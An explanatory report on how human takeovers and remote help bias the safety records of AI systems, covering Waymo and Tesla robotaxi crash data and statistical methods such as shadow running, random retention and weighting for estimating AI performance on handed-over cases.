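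The truck company Waabi claims that its simulated truck matches its real trucks almost exactly, according to TTNews' *Waabi Says Virtual Robotrucks Give Real-World Results*. To show what would have happened without a takeover, the match would have to hold in the situations where drivers step in, but there the takeover prevents anyone from seeing what the real truck would have done. Many researchers also don't check how well their simulations match reality. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a review of how studies compare the two, had to allow for studies with no explicit evaluation.

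Simulated crash rates are hard to compare with takeover rates from real driving, as two studies of Autoware show. *TeraSim* (2025) estimated that Autoware's planning software would crash 0.00416 times per mile in simulated traffic, about 2,000 times as often as an average human driver. Seegert and colleagues recorded about 0.2 takeovers per mile in Germany. If both figures described the same system, about one takeover in 50 would have prevented a crash. But *TeraSim* gave the software perfect information about traffic lights and surrounding objects, while failures to perceive these caused 40 percent of the takeovers in Germany. Seegert and colleagues cite a similar simulated crash rate and treat their higher takeover rate as evidence of a gap between simulation and reality, but this evidence is weak because most takeovers don't prevent a crash.

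Simulating crashes that humans had can't replace simulating takeovers. In *Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues replaced drivers in 72 fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, with Waymo's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 percent of crashes when it replaced the driver who had to respond. Because human drivers failed in these cases, they can show where the AI would do better, but they leave out the cases in which a human would have rescued the AI.

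Engineers can partly check a simulator by restarting it at moments when nobody took over and comparing its prediction with what the car did next. They can also stage dangerous situations on a test track with dummies. But the first method tests mostly easy driving, and the second tests only dangers someone has thought of. A company that has removed its safety drivers can compare its simulated contact rate with the real one, as long as the roads and the software are similar.

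## Does the bias disappear when the safety driver is removed?

Removing the safety driver removes much of the bias. When nobody in the car can take over, no driver can prevent the AI's crashes or handle difficult junctions in its place, so the crashes it causes enter the record. Driverless miles are therefore the most direct evidence of an AI's unaided crash rate. But they leave out the driving that the company won't let the car attempt and the trips that end when the car stops and waits. They also include help from remote staff.

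Most of the public evidence comes from Waymo. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo is the only company that volunteers its driverless mileage, and without mileage nobody can calculate a crash rate.

### Where driverless cars don't go

A driverless car drives only where and when its operator allows. Waymo's published crash comparison doesn't apply to freeways or snowy roads. It covers only surface streets, because the company has driven few miles on freeways, and Waymo's cities get no appreciable snow.

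This kind of selection is easier to correct for than selection by use. The company sets the limits in advance, so researchers can restrict the human comparison to similar places. Within those limits, the cars mostly go where customers ask, and there is no driver to take over on a crowded street. Temporary limits are harder to correct for. If a company pauses its service during a storm, human crashes in that storm still count in the benchmark unless researchers remove them.

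### Waymo's crash comparison

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. About 92 million were in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. The company compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

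| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected with human drivers | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% (85 to 99%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% (77 to 85%) |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% (79 to 85%) |

The crash counts are calculated from Waymo's published rates and percentages. The intervals use the exact Poisson method that Waymo describes for its crash rates. The human rates are treated as known because they are based on billions of miles.

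The human rates come from police-reported crashes and state mileage estimates for passenger vehicles, excluding freeways. Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for the 32 percent of injury crashes it assumes go unreported. Without that correction, the human injury rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction 74 percent. Waymo doesn't correct the other two outcomes for underreporting.

Waymo also adjusts for location, because dense parts of a city generally have higher crash rates. The method is standardization, as with Tesla's road classes, but by area. Waymo weights the human crash rate in each area by the share of its cars' miles driven there, so the benchmark rises when they drive more in dense districts.

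The human benchmark strongly affects the results for individual cities. Waymo's injury-crash rate ranges only from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, but the human rate ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. The estimated reduction is therefore 90 percent in San Francisco and 65 percent in Los Angeles. The overall result is less sensitive to it, since Waymo's overall rate would still be about 65 percent lower if Phoenix's human rate applied everywhere.

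The biggest improvement is in vehicle-to-vehicle injury crashes at intersections, where Waymo had 15 and human drivers would have had 404. The reduction is smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 instead of 169. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles to judge deaths separately.

Waymo's driverless cars in Phoenix had 0.30 airbag crashes per million miles. That is well below the rate of 1.3 implied by Waymo's real and simulated contacts for its 2019 software, but the software and the service area have changed since 2019.

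### Independent checks and objections

IIHS made its own comparison from crash reports filed with NHTSA between 2021 and 2024. Its researchers removed duplicates and incidents that weren't real crashes, then judged that a reasonable person would have reported 22 percent of the remaining 736 to the police. Driverless Waymo cars had 64 of the crashes judged reportable in about 50 million miles, 68 percent fewer per mile than human drivers in the same places. With 64 crashes, the 95 percent interval for the reduction is about 59 to 75 percent.

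That result depends on the researchers' judgment about which Waymo crashes were reportable. If they had counted twice as many, the reduction would have been 36 percent. They would have had to count about three times as many to erase it.

IIHS found an 81 percent reduction in injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's 82 percent, but its city results differ more from Waymo's. The reduction in all police-reportable crashes was only 35 percent in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's crash rate was 4 percent higher than the human rate. The results differ partly because IIHS also counted crashes that only damaged property. If IIHS did not adjust for neighborhoods, its method would also understate the safety of a fleet that drives mostly in dense districts.

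IIHS analyzed the data independently, but the crash reports and the mileage came from the companies. It criticized the federal system, under which companies don't have to report their mileage or whether a human was at the wheel, and concluded that regulators couldn't use it to monitor a large expansion. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the need for mileage by comparing the mix of crash types in driverless and human driving. Its results agree with Waymo's finding of large reductions in intersection and single-vehicle crashes, but that mix can't show how often driverless cars or human drivers crash.

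Koopman's complaint about Tesla's headline figures, that the average car is old, also applies to Waymo's benchmark. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, led by the insurer Swiss Re in collaboration with Waymo. Bodily injury claims were 92 percent lower than for human drivers overall and 90 percent lower than for human drivers of recent models, so the age of the cars explains little of the difference.

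Another objection is that robotaxis often drive empty, so there are fewer people to injure in a crash. Waymo makes the good point that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes that set off airbags fell about as much as crashes that caused injuries.

Waymo still can't adjust its comparison with human drivers for time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages. This matters because crash rates are generally higher late at night. The human benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo defends including them because it wants to measure its effect on existing traffic, but the comparison doesn't show how its cars compare with sober, attentive drivers.

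### Tesla before and after the monitors

Tesla started a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee, called a safety monitor, in each car. It began removing the monitors on January 22, 2026. If the monitors had been preventing many crashes, and nothing else had changed, the crash rate should have risen.

For the first period, *By Tesla’s own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse* (Gioino, 2026) reports 14 crashes and an estimated 800,000 miles by mid-January. For the second, *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) counts 24 driverless crashes in NHTSA's data and nearly 2 million driverless miles through September.

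| | With monitors | Without monitors |
|---|---|---|
| Period | June 2025 to mid-January 2026 | January 22 to September 2026 |
| Reported crashes | 14 | 24 |
| Miles | About 800,000 | Nearly 2 million |
| Crashes per million miles | 17.5 | About 12 |

Motorhead, a newsletter critical of Tesla, counts 19 crashes with monitors, including five that are missing from Gioino's count and have no matching mileage. Motorhead and an earlier source, Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026), both report three driverless crashes in May, where their coverage overlaps.

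On these figures, the crash rate fell by about 30 percent after the monitors left. But there were so few crashes that the 95 percent interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from about 0.3 to 1.4, so the true rate could also have risen. The two mileage figures may also measure different things, since the first is extrapolated from a count of paid miles and the second seems to cover all driverless driving. If the early cars drove a third of their miles without a paying passenger, the first fleet drove 1.2 million miles and its crash rate was also about 12.

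Several other things changed at the same time. Tesla had another year to improve the software. It expanded to Dallas and Houston in April 2026, but by June it had only seven active cars in Dallas and three in Houston. According to Electrek, by July Tesla had not used higher-speed routes without someone in the car, so the driverless cars may have driven on easier roads.

Tesla also introduced a new robotaxi model. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) covers its first two months of service. According to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*, only four of the eight crashes happened in driverless service, at no more than about 5 miles per hour. The two crashes with reported injuries happened in high-speed tests with a test driver, so counting all eight as driverless would wrongly attribute those crashes to the absence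 of a driver.

Reporting changed less. The current thresholds in NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* took effect on June 16, 2025, before Tesla's first reported robotaxi crash, so they cover both periods. But Tesla hid its crash descriptions until May 2026. When it released 17 of them, Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* concluded that the automated system wasn't at fault in most. According to EVwire, the average speed was 5.9 miles per hour.

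The descriptions matter because a monitor can do little when another driver hits a stationary car. A better comparison would count only crashes a monitor might have prevented. In September 2025, while the service still used monitors, a Tesla in Austin turned into a parking lot and hit a metal chain. In May 2026, one in Dallas did the same without a monitor. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* lists a September 2026 report of a car that drove over a pothole at about 29 miles per hour, and a passenger later said they had sought medical care. It is far from clear that a monitor would have steered around the pothole.

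The mixture also weakens Gioino's claim that Tesla's robotaxis are four times worse than human drivers. She compares all the reported crashes with Tesla's figure of one minor collision per 229,000 miles of human driving. Tesla's figure leaves out collisions below a set severity, but the robotaxi reports include contacts at 1 or 2 miles per hour.

The before-and-after comparison can't establish whether the monitors made the service safer. If they had been preventing half of the crashes, the rate without them in the first period would have been 35 per million miles, and the software and routes together would have had to become about three times safer to bring it down to 12. That is possible over a year of development, but it is also possible that the monitors prevented very little. Comparing cars with and without monitors on the same software and streets could narrow this down, if Tesla published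 the mileage of each group.

### Remote assistance and remote driving

People remain part of the system after the safety driver is removed. In remote assistance, a distant employee gives the car information or advice when it meets a situation it can't manage, and the car continues to drive itself. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) quotes a similar industry definition. In remote driving, the distant employee steers and brakes. The difference is who does the driving. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (2026) points out that the design of the employee's workplace doesn't settle this, so a steering wheel on the desk doesn't by itself mean the employee is driving.

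In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how often their remote staff help vehicles and what those staff are allowed to do. All seven refused to disclose the frequency, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey), but they disclosed more about what staff may do. Tesla gave its staff the most authority. At the truck company Aurora, staff can only give advice, and the truck follows it only if it can do so safely, according to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026).

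| Company | Can remote staff drive the vehicle? | What it disclosed about frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | No | Only that it "varies" |
| May Mobility | No, they suggest or approve maneuvers | No figures, because they "could be misleading" |
| Tesla | Yes, as a last resort, taking over at 2 mph or less and driving at up to 10 mph | Nothing beyond "rare cases" |
| Waymo | No, but they can prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph, which had never happened outside training | No rate, but the car resolves most requests before anyone answers |
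| Zoox | No, they assess the scene or suggest a path | No figures |

The frequency of requests can't be worked out from staffing figures either. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for 3,000 cars that drove over 4 million miles a week, or one hour of an agent's time for roughly every 340 miles. There would be a request about every 6 miles if each took 30 seconds and agents were busy half the time, but only every 170 miles if each took three minutes and agents were busy a tenth of the time.

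Waymo argues that the raw number of requests isn't relevant to how well its software performs. That is fair for the crash rate, because its cars had those 183 injury crashes with whatever help they received. But this rate measures the cars and their remote staff together, not the cars alone.

Remote advice is unlikely to prevent many imminent crashes. A safety driver can brake immediately, but Waymo's remote agents take seconds to reply, and Waymo told the senator in a letter that the car avoids collisions by itself. The agents are more likely to affect how the car handles slower problems, such as getting around an obstacle. How often cars receive help would become important if a company cut its remote staff or many cars needed help at once.

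Advice from remote agents can also cause a failure. All the companies told Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous guidance. But the NTSB found that a Waymo car had relied on incorrect information from a remote agent when it illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. One incident is weak evidence of how often this happens, but it shows that the car's own checks can fail.

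### Who was driving when the remote driver crashed?

In July 2025, a Tesla robotaxi in Austin wouldn't move forward, and its safety monitor asked for help. A remote employee took control, accelerated, turned left and drove over the curb into a metal fence at 8 miles per hour. In January 2026, another remote employee drove a robotaxi into a construction barricade at 9 miles per hour. Neither car was carrying passengers, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. In May, a third employee was trying to get a car out of a dead-end road in Houston when the car hit a hidden tree stump at 2 miles per hour.

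Motorhead counts five such crashes by September, three of them after Tesla began removing its monitors. Tesla reported the automated system as "verified engaged" in all five. For two of them, Tesla didn't list a remote operator in the driver field, so a reader would learn about the remote driver only from the written description. Electrek found that the Houston report was the first to list a remote operator in that field.

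This is the reverse of the usual problem, because the record lists the AI and can hide the human who was steering. Someone who analyzed only the coded fields would conclude that the software drove into the fence.

Reclassifying these crashes as simple human error would also be wrong, because in four of the five, the car had stopped or couldn't proceed before the employee took over. The software failed to complete the trip, and the employee then failed to recover the car safely. The crashes belong in the driverless service's crash rate, because both failures put passengers and other road users at risk. In an analysis of how well the software steers, they should count as failures to proceed, not as collisions. Leaving out the three later crashes would lower the driverless rate from about 12 to 10.5 per million miles.

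Both analyses need crash reports that record who was steering at impact, when the automated system last had control and why the human took over. The time matters because the federal rule covers crashes within thirty seconds of the system's use. If a remote driver had been steering for longer than that, a company could argue that it didn't have to report the crash.

Electrek observes that every remote intervention in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision. That is inevitable, because successful interventions don't produce crash reports. Nobody can tell whether five crashes is a lot without knowing how often Tesla's staff drive remotely.

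### A car that stops can still have failed

A driverless car that can't continue is supposed to reach a safe state by itself, usually by pulling over or stopping. If it stops in a traffic lane and nobody hits it, the stop adds nothing to the crash count, even though it may block an ambulance or strand the passengers.

In December 2025, a large power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic signals, and Waymo cars stopped on the roads. According to the California State Assembly, the cars eventually completed their trips and returned to their depot, and Waymo later updated the software to handle dark signals better. A crash count could give every car that stopped without being hit a perfect record for that evening. Human drivers who kept going through the dark junctions took some risk of a crash, but they reached their destinations and cleared the road.

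Stopping therefore works much like a handoff. The car avoids the hard part of the trip, and either the difficulty passes or a human comes to deal with it. The calculation for takeovers doesn't apply directly, because a stopped car that nobody helps will usually stay where it is instead of crashing. The harm is then mostly delay and obstruction, which needs its own measure. Otherwise a company could lower its crash rate by making its cars stop more readily, and the added delay and obstruction would go uncounted.

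Stopping can also lead to crashes. As Waymo points out, its comparison includes any crash in which another vehicle hits its stopped car, and the 48 percent reduction in front-to-rear injury crashes suggests that the harm from sudden stops doesn't outweigh the benefits. But the comparison leaves out crashes in which nobody touches the Waymo car, to match the way police records count vehicles. If a driver swerves around a stopped robotaxi and hits a cyclist, the crash won't count against Waymo.

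Nobody knows how common these stops have been. In January 2023, San Francisco's transportation authority reported that driverless cars had blocked lanes for minutes to hours. It learned of the stops mainly from emergency calls, social media and the press, and thought most had probably gone unreported, because most of the known ones happened late at night, when few people were around to notice. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) found that many of the incidents it reviewed needed first responders, either to reach the remote staff or to switch off the self-driving system by hand. California now requires companies to report cars that a human has to retrieve or drive away, but a car that waits for an hour and then drives off by itself may not count.

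Moving out of the way isn't always safer either. In October 2023, a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi stopped, then dragged the pedestrian 20 feet while moving out of the way.

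## Which study designs measure the AI on the cases humans take?

A company can keep its supervisors and still learn how its AI would do without them. To do this, it needs *c*, the harm rate that the cases with takeovers would have had if the AI had continued. Several study designs can estimate *c* or narrow its range. These designs work best when the AI gives an answer that someone can check later, such as a diagnosis. Urgent takeovers in traffic are much harder to study, because most of the designs need the AI to finish at least some of the cases that worried its supervisor.

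### Shadow running

In shadow running, the AI records a decision on every case while a human does the work without seeing those decisions. Hospitals call this shadow mode or silent deployment. Researchers then compare the AI's decisions with the observed outcomes or another reference standard, as *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* describes. A company whose AI is already in use can do the same for handoffs alone by having the AI record the decision it would have made each time it passes a case to a human.

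Suppose an AI reads 10,000 chest X-rays and passes 1,000 of them to a radiologist. It makes 90 errors in the 9,000 it keeps. Later tests show that, on the other 1,000, the radiologist was wrong 50 times and the AI's hidden answers were wrong 120 times, so *c* is 12 percent. Together, the AI and the radiologist made 140 errors. The AI alone would have made 210, an error rate of 2.1 percent, which is about twice its 1 percent rate on the cases it kept.

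This works because a patient either has a tumor or doesn't, whatever the AI answers. It also requires hiding the AI's answer from the people doing the work. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* reports a British hospital evaluation in which radiologists and other clinicians could not see the AI's output, so there was no risk that they would trust it too readily. The hospital used the results to choose settings and prepare its safety documents.

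Hiding the AI's answer can be an ethical problem if the answer is useful. *Transforming sepsis management* points out that silent deployment complicates informed consent, because the AI may detect a danger that nobody acts on. It also complicates equipoise, the principle that a trial should compare options only when experts don't know which is better. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a 2026 review that found no formal guidance for silent trials in healthcare. The review also found wide differences in how researchers describe and report them, so two studies called silent trials may not be comparable.

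### When the outcome is missing too

Recording the AI's answer to a case is useful only if someone learns the right answer. Alexander D'Amour, a researcher at Google DeepMind, once advised a company that wanted an AI to approve small loans. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025), he explains that the company could easily check the AI when it would have refused a loan that the human loan officers approved, because the company knew whether the borrower repaid. When the AI would have approved a loan that the officers refused, there was no repayment record to check it against. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

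The bail study by Ben-Michael and colleagues shows how much shadow running can still achieve. The judge and the tool disagreed in 284 of the 943 cases where the judge did not see the tool's recommendation. In 195 of these, the judge released someone for whom the tool recommended cash bail, so the researchers could see whether the person then missed court or committed a crime. In the other 89, the judge required cash bail from someone the tool would have released without it. Apart from sampling error, all the uncertainty in comparing the tool's accuracy with the judge's comes from those 89 cases, about 9 percent of the total.

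### Why shadow running is weaker for driving

A car's steering changes where the car is a second later, so the AI's later decisions depend on its earlier ones. Suppose a shadow AI's steering would always take the car 5 centimeters too far left each second. A human driver keeps the car centered, so the log shows a series of 5-centimeter errors. If the AI were steering and never corrected itself, the car would be a meter off center after 20 seconds and probably out of its lane. A good AI would correct itself, but the log can't show whether this one would, because the human never lets the car drift that far.

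Engineers call a test on recorded driving "open-loop" and a test in which the AI's actions take effect "closed-loop". *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives several reasons why their results differ. In an open-loop test, the AI faces only the situations the expert driver's choices led to. The scoring often penalizes it for a reasonable maneuver that differs from the expert's, and other road users don't react to what it would have done. Some newer open-loop scores that account for safety predict closed-loop results better, but they still sometimes rank systems in the wrong order.

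A model's error on recorded driving can be a poor guide to how well it drives. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026) cites results in which models had similar errors on recordings but succeeded in anywhere from 20 to 100 percent of complex urban scenarios when they drove.

Shadow running can also make a driving AI look worse than it is. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) compared a driving model trained on recorded driving with a version trained by driving in simulation. On recorded scenes, the first version's planned paths avoided collisions 76.5 percent of the time and the second's 53.4 percent. The researchers explain that training in simulation focused on one point of the planned path, while the score covers the whole path. The lower score is therefore weak evidence that the second version would crash more.

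The researchers also tested models in a real car while a rule-based program drove, and they paired some test runs with control runs. After extra training, one model's score for braking in response to hazards rose from 0 to as much as 0.64, but its rate of unnecessary braking stayed at 100 percent. A company that ran its AI in shadow only during takeovers could miss a fault like this, because a car that brakes all the time will also brake when there is danger.

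In driving, shadow running is most useful for questions that don't depend on what happens next, such as whether the AI detected a pedestrian or identified a traffic light correctly. To learn whether the car would have hit the pedestrian, engineers need counterfactual simulation or a study design in which the AI acts.

### Random retention

In random retention, a company leaves a random share of the handoffs with the AI and scales up the result. Suppose an AI that processes insurance forms hands 10,000 of them to staff in a year. The company picks 200 of these at random and lets the AI finish them. The AI makes errors on 4, or 2 percent, which implies about 200 errors if it had finished all 10,000. With only 4 errors, the 95 percent interval runs from about 55 to 500. If the company had left 2,000 forms with the AI and found 40 errors, the interval would have narrowed to about 140 to 270,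 but the AI would have made ten times as many errors.

Payment companies have a similar problem with fraud, because once software blocks a payment, nobody finds out whether it was fraudulent. Manapat's *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models* describes how Stripe can evaluate its fraud models correctly by adding some randomness to their live decisions. By letting through a few randomly chosen suspicious payments, a company can see how many are honest and collect unbiased data for training the next model.

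The estimate is reliable only if chance alone decides which cases stay with the AI. Suppose staff become nervous about 20 of the 200 forms and finish those themselves. The AI makes 4 errors in the other 180, an error rate of 2.2 percent. But if it would have got all 20 wrong, its true error rate is 24 in 200, or 12 percent. The company should at least report how many cases staff took back. Medical trials normally handle such departures by analyzing cases by assigned group.

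Measuring a harm rate this way is ethically limited because it means allowing some of the harm. Suppose drivers take over 10,000 times and the car would have crashed in 1 percent of those cases. If a company told drivers not to intervene in 200 of them, it should expect two crashes. With two crashes, the 95 percent interval for the crash rate would still run from about 0.1 to 3.6 percent. No responsible company would tell a driver to sit still while the car headed for a stopped truck, and such an imprecise estimate makes the experiment even harder to defend.

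Random retention is acceptable where someone can catch or reverse the AI's mistakes, such as when a clerk can check a form before the company pays out or the company can refund an overcharged customer. It is also easier to justify when nobody knows whether the AI or the human would do better. But if a company leaves out the dangerous handoffs, its estimate doesn't cover them. If 7,000 of the 10,000 forms were harmless enough to include, the 2 percent error rate would apply only to those 7,000 and might be far too low for the other 3,000.

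### Comparing cases at the deferral threshold

When an AI defers to humans by a fixed rule, researchers can compare the two on similar cases without running an experiment. Suppose an AI passes a scan to a doctor whenever its confidence is below 80 percent. Scans at 79 and 81 percent are probably about equally difficult, but doctors read the first and the AI reads the second.

An analyst can plot the error rate against confidence and fit a line on each side of the threshold, giving the most weight to the nearest cases. If the AI's line reaches 6 percent at the threshold and the doctors' line reaches 4 percent, handing over scans at that point prevents about 2 errors per 100 scans. Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design because it measures the jump in the error rate at the threshold. It also estimates the AI's error rate on the scans that the AI only just hands over, which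 is 6 percent here.

Palomba and colleagues, who developed this method for deferral, consider two scenarios. In the first, the evaluator can see the AI's answers on all cases, as in shadow running, and can compare them with the humans' answers on the cases the AI handed over. In the second, the evaluator sees the AI's answers only on the cases it kept, as could happen in an outside audit if the owner refused to disclose the rest. The evaluator then uses regression discontinuity to estimate the effect of deferral.

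They tested both scenarios on four real datasets and one synthetic one, using seven deferral systems. They set the thresholds so that the AI kept between 10 and 90 percent of cases. In the first scenario, when the AI kept 80 percent of chest X-rays, humans were right about 21 percentage points more often than the AI on the rest. The gain from handing over was 26 points for male patients, but smaller and not statistically significant for female patients. An average over all handoffs can therefore hide a group that benefits little.

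In the second scenario, most results on real data were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The test sets were small, and the gap between human and AI may also have been small near the threshold. Hate speech was an exception. With one system that kept 90 percent of posts, human accuracy at the threshold was about 35 percentage points higher than the AI's.

The synthetic data show why the comparison doesn't measure performance on cases far from the threshold. When the AI kept only 20 percent of cases, humans did about 36 points worse than the AI at the threshold, but on average they did better than it would have across all the cases it handed over. The AI could have handled the cases near the threshold well, and the humans' advantage came from cases further away. Extending the result at the threshold to every handoff would have led to the false conclusion that deferral was harmful.

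The opposite mistake, applying the result at the threshold to cases far below it, is more dangerous for a safety record. In the example with the scans, the AI's error rate is 6 percent at 80 percent confidence, but at 30 percent confidence it could be 10 percent or 70 percent, and the jump at the threshold would be the same. A company can learn more by using different thresholds for different batches of cases. If it tried 60, 70 and 80 percent, it could estimate the effect across that range, but not below 60 percent, provided the human experts and the AI's pattern of errors were similar from batch to batch.

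The design also assumes that if the AI handled the cases on both sides of the threshold, its error rate would change smoothly across it, and that the same is true of the doctors. This is plausible for the AI but may be false for the doctors if they try harder when they know the AI has declined a case. Palomba and colleagues recommend checking whether an unusual number of cases fall just on one side of the threshold, which would suggest that someone is manipulating the scores. Analysts can also look for jumps in things the threshold shouldn't affect, such as patients' ages, or for jumps at fake thresholds. Passing these checks makes the assumption more credible but doesn't prove it.

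This design doesn't fit most takeovers in driving because drivers don't use a score to decide when to take over. It could apply when a car hands back control by a fixed rule, but the car would have to record the score each time.

### Weighting the kept cases

When a system hands over difficult cases often but not always, the difficult cases it keeps can stand in for the ones it hands over. In *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers*, Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas (2023) treat each case an AI declines as missing data and estimate how well the AI would have done if it had not been allowed to decline. One of their motivating examples is a car that hands control back to a driver who isn't paying attention. The car's next decision then matters a great deal, even though the system was designed to leave it to the driver.

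In one of their examples, an AI receives 50 easy cases and 50 hard ones. It gets every easy case right and 80 percent of the hard ones. It keeps all the easy cases but only 10 hard ones, of which it gets 8 right. Its accuracy on the cases it keeps is 58 out of 60, or 97 percent.

Inverse-probability weighting corrects this by counting each kept case as one divided by its chance of being kept. Each easy case counts once because its chance is 100 percent, and each hard case counts five times because its chance is 20 percent. The estimated accuracy is (50 + 8 × 5) / 100, or 90 percent, which is what the AI would have achieved on all 100 cases.

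A second AI might be right on only 60 percent of the hard cases and hand over as many of them as the first. It would then be right on 56 of the 60 cases it keeps, or 93 percent, so it would look nearly as good as the first. After weighting, its accuracy would be 80 percent, 10 points lower than the first AI's.

The method needs every kind of case to stay with the AI sometimes. If both AIs handed over every hard case, both would score 100 percent on the cases they kept, and no weighting could show that one was worse. It is also a problem if the AI very rarely keeps some kinds of case. If an AI keeps 1 in 1,000 of its hardest cases, each case it keeps counts as 1,000, so one mistake can change the result a lot.

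Choe and colleagues recommend a more stable version called doubly robust estimation. It predicts the AI's performance on every case from the case's features, then uses the weighted kept cases to correct the predictions. They tested it 1,000 times on simulated data, where they knew the true value. A 95 percent interval should miss the true value about 5 percent of the time.

| Method, using flexible statistical models | How often the 95% interval missed the truth | Average width of the interval |
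|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | 91% | 0.01 |
| Weighting alone | 3% | 0.12 |
| Doubly robust | 5% | 0.06 |

The doubly robust intervals contained the true value about as often as they should, and they were half as wide as those from weighting alone. But the statistical models have to suit the data. With simple linear models, the doubly robust interval never contained the true value.

### What the log doesn't contain

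Weighting also assumes that kept and handed-over cases with the same recorded features are equally risky. This is reasonable when the AI decides what to hand over, because it can use only its own inputs, which the evaluator can also record. It is much less reasonable when a human decides.

Suppose a log contains 1,000 approaches to the same kind of junction in the rain. Drivers take over in 500 of them, and the AI has one crash in the other 500. Weighting would count that crash twice, giving an estimate of two crashes in 1,000 approaches. But drivers may have taken over when they saw a pedestrian about to step out, and the log doesn't record the pedestrian. If the AI would have crashed in 20 of those cases, it would have had 21 crashes in 1,000 approaches without takeovers.

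*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring such hidden factors makes evaluations misleading, and instead calculates a range for the AI's performance. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, take a similar approach to algorithms for decisions such as bail and credit. They give an exact answer only if the recorded features account for which outcomes are missing and the outcome is sometimes observed for every kind of case. Without the first assumption, they calculate what the data can rule out.

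Agreement among humans causes another problem. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that when experts decide which outcomes anyone sees, we can't assume every case has a reasonable chance of being observed. If a car heads straight for a wall, practically every driver will take over, so there are almost no cases where the AI kept control to weight.

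One response to this problem is to assume a bad outcome wherever the experts consistently agree. For cars, this would mean assuming that the system would have crashed if left in control whenever nearly every driver would take over. The resulting crash estimate would be cautious, but it could be far too high, because nearly every driver also takes over for reasons other than avoiding a crash, such as when the system can't follow the planned exit from a highway.

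### Should an AI have to keep some hard cases?

Palomba and colleagues object that Choe and colleagues' approach requires an AI to decline cases partly at random. They consider this impractical and unethical when a human expert is available, because a patient's care would depend on chance. The objection is strong if the AI's answer takes effect.

Choe and colleagues make a milder proposal, that regulators require companies to give evaluators a version of the AI that reveals its answer in at least an agreed share of the cases it would decline. The evaluators can test this version on held-out data without treating anyone differently, and the company doesn't have to disclose everything about its product. For diagnosis, this answers most of the ethical objection. It helps less with driving, because an evaluator who sees the car's planned steering still doesn't know how the situation would have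 ended.

AI systems that recommend treatments have a related problem, since a different treatment could have changed what happened to the patient. *AI as an intervention* recommends silent trials and off-policy evaluation. In the simplest form of off-policy evaluation, researchers look at patients whose doctors chose the treatment the AI would have chosen, and weight them to represent all patients. Like other weighting methods, it can't evaluate a treatment for a kind of patient who never received it.

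### Differences between supervisors

Some supervisors take over more often than others, and this difference can reveal how the AI does in some of the cases that only the stricter ones take. The idea comes from research on bail, where a lenient judge might release someone whom a stricter one would keep in jail. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) used such differences between judges to compare algorithms with human decisions.

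The same idea works for takeovers if a company assigns cases to supervisors at random. Suppose strict and lenient supervisors each receive 100,000 cases.

| | Strict supervisors | Lenient supervisors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases taken over | 5,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Cases the AI kept | 95,000 | 99,000 | 4,000 |
| Harms in kept cases | 10 | 50 | 40 |

Because the two groups received similar cases, the 40 additional harms must come from the 4,000 additional cases that lenient supervisors left with the AI. The AI's harm rate in those cases is therefore 1 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 0.6 to 1.4 percent. The harm rate in the cases that strict supervisors left with the AI was about 0.01 percent, so applying that rate to the 4,000 additional cases would have understated the AI's harm rate by a factor of about 100.

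This result doesn't cover the 1,000 cases that even lenient supervisors took over, which are probably the most dangerous. But it narrows the estimate of how many harms the AI could cause in 100,000 cases if nobody took over. The strict supervisors' record alone gives a range of 10 to 5,010, while the lenient supervisors' record gives a range of 50 to 1,050.

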